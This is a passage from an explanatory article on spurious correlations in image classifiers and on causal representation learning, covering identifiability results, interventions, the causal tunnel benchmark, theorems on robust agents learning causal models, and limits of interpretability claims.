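Removing the connections a classifier uses to detect the patch can also remove useful information. When Le and colleagues removed connections in a way meant to preserve performance on everything except harmless moles with patches, accuracy on malignant moles without patches fell from 57% to about 49%. Some connections seem to be used both to detect the patch and to diagnose the mole. In vision transformers, a newer type of network, neurons that respond only to the patch were harder to find, and some parts of the network responded to both the mole and the patch. It may therefore be impossible to switch off the misleading feature without also affecting the diagnosis.

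### Large pretrained models

Models like CLIP learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, which cover far more environments than one photographer's pictures of cows. If variety were enough, these models should rely less on surroundings. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested 194 publicly available models of this kind from 16 families, trained on 24 datasets. Making the models larger was not enough to mitigate bias. The size and curation of the training data more reliably predicted how well a model withstood spurious correlations. This fits the theory of invariance, since enlarging a network adds no new environments to its training data.

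These models have no single set of training labels, so it is less clear what counts as a spurious correlation. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) suggests that links between features and concepts can persist from pretraining and cause errors even without training for a particular task. It also examines whether a model can learn to ignore misleading features in general, including ones it has not seen, which would remove the need to list them in advance.

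Accuracy on unusual backgrounds is only indirect evidence of what these models use. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which tested 18 versions of CLIP, cautions that accuracy can fall for reasons other than reliance on the background, and that a model can score well without using the object. Accuracy might fall, for instance, because animals photographed in unusual places are also smaller or partly hidden. The paper therefore introduces a dataset of controlled variants of pictures.

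The problem also affects models that answer in words. According to *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026), these models still report objects that are not in the picture, partly because those objects often appear with the same background. Many evaluations only count these errors, without separating answers based on the object from answers based on its surroundings. A model that correctly reports a cow in a meadow could have used either, so it still needs to be tested on pictures of an empty meadow and of a cow on a beach.

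## Can causal variables be learned from images?

Someone who tests a classifier on a cow on a beach has already decided to vary the cow and the beach. The picture contains only pixels, and causes in the world do not act on pixels. When wind topples a tricycle, thousands of pixels in the next photograph change together, but none of them changed any of the others. To work out causes from photographs alone, a program would therefore need to find the variables as well as the causal relations between them, a task researchers call causal representation learning.

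### Hidden variables behind a picture

The usual set-up assumes that hidden variables z₁, …, z_d follow a structural causal model, and that an unknown function g, the mixing function, turns them into an image x:

zᵢ = fᵢ(direct causes of zᵢ, noise)

x = g(z₁, …, z_d)

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with drawings of two balls in a box. The hidden variables are the balls' coordinates, and one ball's position influences the other's. The program receives only the drawings and has to recover the coordinates.

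Many older methods looked for hidden variables that are statistically independent. In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) object that people often distinguish things that are not independent, such as a sink and a mirror in a picture. These are two variables instead of one because somebody could change either without changing the other.

Most of the theory also assumes that g is invertible, meaning that two different scenes never produce the same picture. This assumption fails if a hedge completely hides a tricycle, because the picture would look the same without the tricycle.

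### Two descriptions of the same pictures

One approach is to train an encoder that compresses each picture into a few numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from them. Even perfect rebuilding doesn't determine what the numbers mean, because any reversible scrambling of them works just as well if the decoder unscrambles them first.

Suppose z₁ is the position of a tricycle on the pavement and z₂ is the brightness of the light. They are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Define two new variables by rotating the old ones through 45 degrees:

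w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

w₁ and w₂ each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because they are jointly Gaussian, they are independent. A second mixing function could convert w₁ and w₂ back into position and brightness, then produce the same picture. Both descriptions therefore give every picture the same probability, so more photographs would not help to choose between them. They differ only in what it means to change one variable. Raising w₁ by 1 while w₂ stays fixed shifts the tricycle by 0.71 and brightens the light by 0.71.

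Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) explain in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* that other distributions do not solve the problem if the mixing function can take any form. The problem is also harder when one hidden variable affects another. Let A be the brightness of a street lamp and B = A + E the brightness of the wet pavement below it, where A and E are independent with variance 1. A camera with two pixels records A in one and B in the other. In a rival description, the hidden variables are A and E, neither affects the other, one pixel shows A, and the other shows A + E. Both descriptions produce the same images, but the rival has no arrow from lamp to pavement. Squires and colleagues show that, in the linear models they study, observational data always allow such a rival with independent hidden variables.

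### How interventions separate the descriptions

Suppose someone makes the lamp vary more, raising the variance of A from 1 to 4. The covariance between the two pixels also rises from 1 to 4, as both descriptions predict. They then restore the lamp and cover the pavement with a screen whose brightness they set at random. The covariance drops to 0, while the lamp's pixel still has variance 1. The rival description can't reproduce this by changing just one of its variables. Changing E would leave the covariance at 1, and changing A enough to remove the covariance would stop the lamp's pixel from varying.

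Squires and colleagues prove a general version of this, under four assumptions:

1. Each hidden variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent noise.
2. Each observed number is a weighted sum of the hidden variables. The weights are the same in all the data, and the hidden variables could be calculated from the observed numbers by anyone who knew them.
3. The data include a set without interventions and at least one set with an intervention on each hidden variable.
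4. Each intervention targets one variable and is perfect, which means that it removes all influence from that variable's causes. The variable may still be random.

The data then determine the causal graph, the target of each intervention and all the weights, apart from the numbering of the variables. With d hidden variables, d interventions are enough, and in the worst case all d are necessary. If the interventions change the influence of a variable's causes without removing it, the data generally determine only which variables are upstream of which, not which causes are direct. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) studies this weaker kind of intervention, and its results require the further assumption that mixing the variables cannot cancel an intervention's effects.

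Results of this kind usually guarantee that the variables can be recovered "up to permutation and scaling". If the lamp's brightness is 2 and the pavement's is 3, a program might list the pavement first, multiply its value by −0.5 and multiply the lamp's by 3, returning −1.5 and 6. It must use the same order and multipliers for every picture, and neither number may mix the two variables. Squires and colleagues fix the units by convention, so only the order remains undetermined. Someone still has to look at the pictures to find out which number represents the lamp.

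Von Kügelgen and colleagues drop the requirement that anything be linear, but their data requirements are stricter. For two hidden variables, they need data without interventions and data from one perfect intervention on each variable, and they assume a condition that rules out coincidences between the mechanisms. For more variables, they need two different perfect interventions on each and must know which pairs of datasets share a target. They also assume that the number of variables is known. The program can recover each variable only up to a smooth stretching of its scale, so it cannot predict the exact result of an intervention. It can still measure the strength of each causal influence, which is the same in all the equivalent descriptions.

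Ahuja and colleagues use a simpler argument for interventions that fix a variable at one value. Suppose the second ball stays at the same height throughout one set of drawings. Their encoder is trained so that every drawing can be reconstructed perfectly from its outputs, and one output must stay constant across that set. If the mixing function is a suitable kind of polynomial, each output must be a weighted sum of the true coordinates plus a constant. If the constant output gave weight to any other coordinate, it would change when that coordinate changed, so it can depend only on the second ball's height.

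Ahuja and colleagues note that this argument also works if nobody intervened and someone just selected drawings with the ball at that height. A program can therefore find a variable this way without learning what the variable affects. For example, selecting photographs with the same depth of snow could help a program isolate snow as a variable, but not find out whether snow attracts wolves.

Almost no collection of ordinary photographs includes a perfect intervention on everything in the scene. Biology may be a better fit, because researchers can alter genes one at a time. Squires and colleagues fitted their model to measurements from 90,000 lung-cancer cells with different mutations. They then treated the fitted model as the truth and recovered it from simulated data, but they used between one million and 100 million samples.

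### Features that change what an observer does

Chalupka and colleagues ask which features of an image cause a behaviour in response to it, such as a person pressing a button or a neuron firing, which lets them avoid the hidden scene. In their main example, a hidden variable H makes a vertical bar appear in the image and also makes the behaviour more likely, without acting through the bar. A horizontal bar is not linked to H, but seeing it makes the behaviour more likely.

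Suppose, using invented numbers, that H is present half the time, independently of the horizontal bar. The chance of the behaviour is 10% when neither is present. H adds 30 percentage points, and a horizontal bar adds 50. An experimenter who draws a vertical bar does not change H.

| Bars in the picture | Chance of the behaviour in collected data | Chance when an experimenter makes the picture |
|---|---|---|
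| None | 10% | 25% |
| Vertical | 40% | 25% |
| Horizontal | 60% | 75% |
| Both | 90% | 75% |

Two pictures i and j belong to the same observational class if P(T | i) = P(T | j), where T is the behaviour. They belong to the same causal class if P(T | man(i)) = P(T | man(j)), where "man" means that an experimenter has produced the picture. The visual cause of the behaviour is the feature that distinguishes the causal classes. Here there are four observational classes but two causal ones, and the visual cause is the horizontal bar.

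By the Causal Coarsening Theorem, each causal class consists of whole observational classes in almost all models of this form. An experimenter can therefore test one picture from each observational class, four in this example, and apply each result to the rest of that class. The exceptions are exact coincidences. If H and the horizontal bar each added 40 points, pictures with only a vertical bar and pictures with only a horizontal bar would both have a 50% chance in the collected data, but 30% and 70% in the experiment. When data are limited, a near-coincidence could presumably also lead the experimenter to apply a result to the wrong pictures.

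Chalupka and colleagues also trained a network to edit pictures to switch the behaviour on or off. In a simulation of the bars, almost 40% of its first edits failed. After 20 rounds of trying edits and learning from the results, about 6% failed, and the network had learned not to change the vertical bar. In a second experiment, online workers judged handwritten digits that a network had altered to look like other digits.

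*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) extends the theory by grouping effects as well as causes into classes, and *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends it to continuous variables by dividing them into bins.

The theory assumes that the behaviour comes after the image and is not shown in it, so we cannot use it to ask whether the pavement in a photograph is a cause of the tricycle. It does apply to an image classifier. Nothing except the image affects a classifier's score, so the observational and causal classes are the same, and the visual cause of the score is whatever feature the classifier computes. This answer is correct but rather uninformative, because people who want an explanation still need a description of that feature.

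### A tunnel with five known causes

Researchers have mostly tested causal representation learning methods on artificial data that meet the methods' assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) instead uses a real apparatus, a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarising filters between them. The researchers set the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters, then tested whether three methods could recover these five inputs from the tunnel's pictures and sensor readings.

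One method, contrastive causal representation learning, uses data from interventions. To test it, the researchers made the inputs depend on each other according to a linear causal model, intervened on each input in turn and collected 60,000 pictures. The average correlation between the recovered and true inputs was 0.285, where 1 is perfect, and five runs produced very different causal graphs. Replacing the tunnel with a noise-free simulator raised the correlation to 0.891. The researchers conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the process that turns inputs into pictures.

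The multiview method extracts what two kinds of measurement have in common. It recovered the three colours from images and light-sensor readings, but failed to recover a filter's angle from images and the angle sensor's reading, even though that reading almost exactly equalled the angle. The third method, CITRIS, uses sequences of images and a record of which input the experimenter changed at each step. It failed on both the real and the simulated data.

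An ordinary network trained with the correct answers could read all five inputs from new pictures, so the pictures did contain the information. Gamella and colleagues also searched many settings and reproduced synthetic experiments from the original papers to rule out mistakes in their code. They could not exclude that a different network design or more data would have made the multiview method or CITRIS work. They later corrected the paper after discussions with other researchers, mainly to clarify whether different inputs always give different pictures and to fix an incorrect statement about a score.

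The test can't show whether real causes follow the models that the methods assume, because the researchers chose how the inputs affected each other. Gamella and colleagues also point out that success in the tunnel would not guarantee success elsewhere. But the failures are a good reason to doubt that these methods would work on ordinary photographs, since a street contains far more variables than the tunnel and nobody can set them one at a time.

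### Must a robust agent have learned the causes?

Perhaps a program could learn causal structure without a method designed for it, simply by having to perform well when the world changes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a theorem to this effect. An agent, in their sense, is anything that chooses a decision to achieve a goal, so a classifier that tries to give correct labels counts as one. The theorem has four main conditions:

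1. The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its reward.
2. The best decision depends on what the environment is like.
3. The agent makes the best decision after any local intervention, and after any random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, for instance by fixing or shifting its value.
4. The agent is told which intervention has happened.

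For almost all environments, an observer could then reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything upstream of the reward by watching the agent's decisions. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction has errors roughly proportional to the shortfall and may miss weak causal links.

The proof varies a mixture of interventions until the agent changes its guess. In the two invented worlds of wolves and huskies whose photographs have the same counts, suppose an agent has to guess the animal at a site without seeing it. It knows that someone will cover the ground with snow with probability q, and will otherwise replace the animal with a husky. If snow attracts wolves, the chance of a wolf is 0.74q, so the best guess changes from "husky" to "wolf" when q passes 68%. If a cold climate brings both the snow and the wolves, the chance is 0.5q, and "wolf" is never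 the better guess. We can therefore learn from the agent's guesses whether snow attracts wolves, which we can't learn from the photographs.

Richens and Everitt apply this to classification. A program that has learned exactly how often labels and features occur together may still lack the causal direction between them. Without it, the program cannot adapt to every such change. A method guaranteed to adapt to all of these changes must get the missing causal information from additional data or from assumptions. Existing image classifiers often fail when only the background changes, so the theorem does not imply that they have learned causal models.

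*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises several objections. One is that real agents have to detect changes with their own senses, whereas the theorem's agent is told about them. Richens and Everitt have a good answer: coping with a known change is easier than coping with an unknown one, so the harder task requires all the knowledge that the easier one does.

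The post's objection to the term "world model" is stronger. The theorem shows that an observer could extract a causal model from an agent's behaviour by asking it enough questions. It doesn't show that the agent contains or uses such a model, so someone looking inside a network might not find one. The observer also has to phrase the questions in terms of variables such as snow. Richens and Everitt see their result as a justification for causal representation learning, but it assumes the variables are already known, and discovering them is the hard part for images.

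Later work covers agents whose actions change the world. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that can pursue many goals, and finds that an agent that cares only about the next step need not learn how likely its actions are to succeed. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average and allows the agent to choose at random. Its proof uses bets. Suppose pushing a tricycle topples it 70% of the time, and a robot must bet on whether ten pushes will topple it more than k times. A good robot bets yes when k is 6 or less and no when k is 7 or more, which shows that the probability is roughly 70%. Bets on a single push would show only whether the probability is above 50%.

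Nayebi's result recovers the probable effects of actions, but generally not the causal relations between things present at the same moment. A robot could therefore do well on all these bets without determining whether a child is on the pavement because of the tricycle or the tricycle because of the child. Nayebi also shows that knowing the effects of each action is not generally enough to say what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently.

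### What can findings about a network's features support?

Joshi and colleagues apply the theory of causal representation learning to research on how language models work internally. They sort claims by Pearl's three levels of causal question: what goes together, what changes after an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They judged a claim's strength partly from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers sometimes use loosely, so the figure counts possible overstatements.

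A network's internal values can be ambiguous in the same way as the tricycle's position and the brightness of the light. Joshi and colleagues discuss sparse autoencoders, which rewrite these values as combinations of a few active features. Several sets of features can rebuild the values about equally well, so a good reconstruction does not show that the network uses a particular feature.

The ambiguity also affects Lopez-Paz and colleagues' photo experiment, which treated each of 512 feature scores as a stand-in for something in the scene. Rotating those scores and adjusting the second network to undo the rotation would leave the category scores unchanged. But NCC would receive different scatterplots and might rank the new features differently. The agreement between NCC's rankings and the boxes around objects was therefore found using one set of coordinates, and accurate classification alone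 does not show that this set is the right one.

How much this matters depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues argue that mixed variables are enough for sorting inputs into two classes, because a classifier can unmix them, but that editing one piece of a model's knowledge requires each variable separately. Other researchers prefer to judge methods by their success at useful tasks, whether or not the features are unique. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task carries over to new conditions only if the evidence rules out other explanations that would fail there. Someone who claims to have found a cause needs that evidence, though an engineer who monitors a classifier in one hospital may not.

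No method can separate things that never vary separately in its data. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, the sentiment and topic of texts always change together, so even a method with a guarantee would recover only their combination. Likewise, a program could not separate the child from the tricycle if every photograph showed both or neither.
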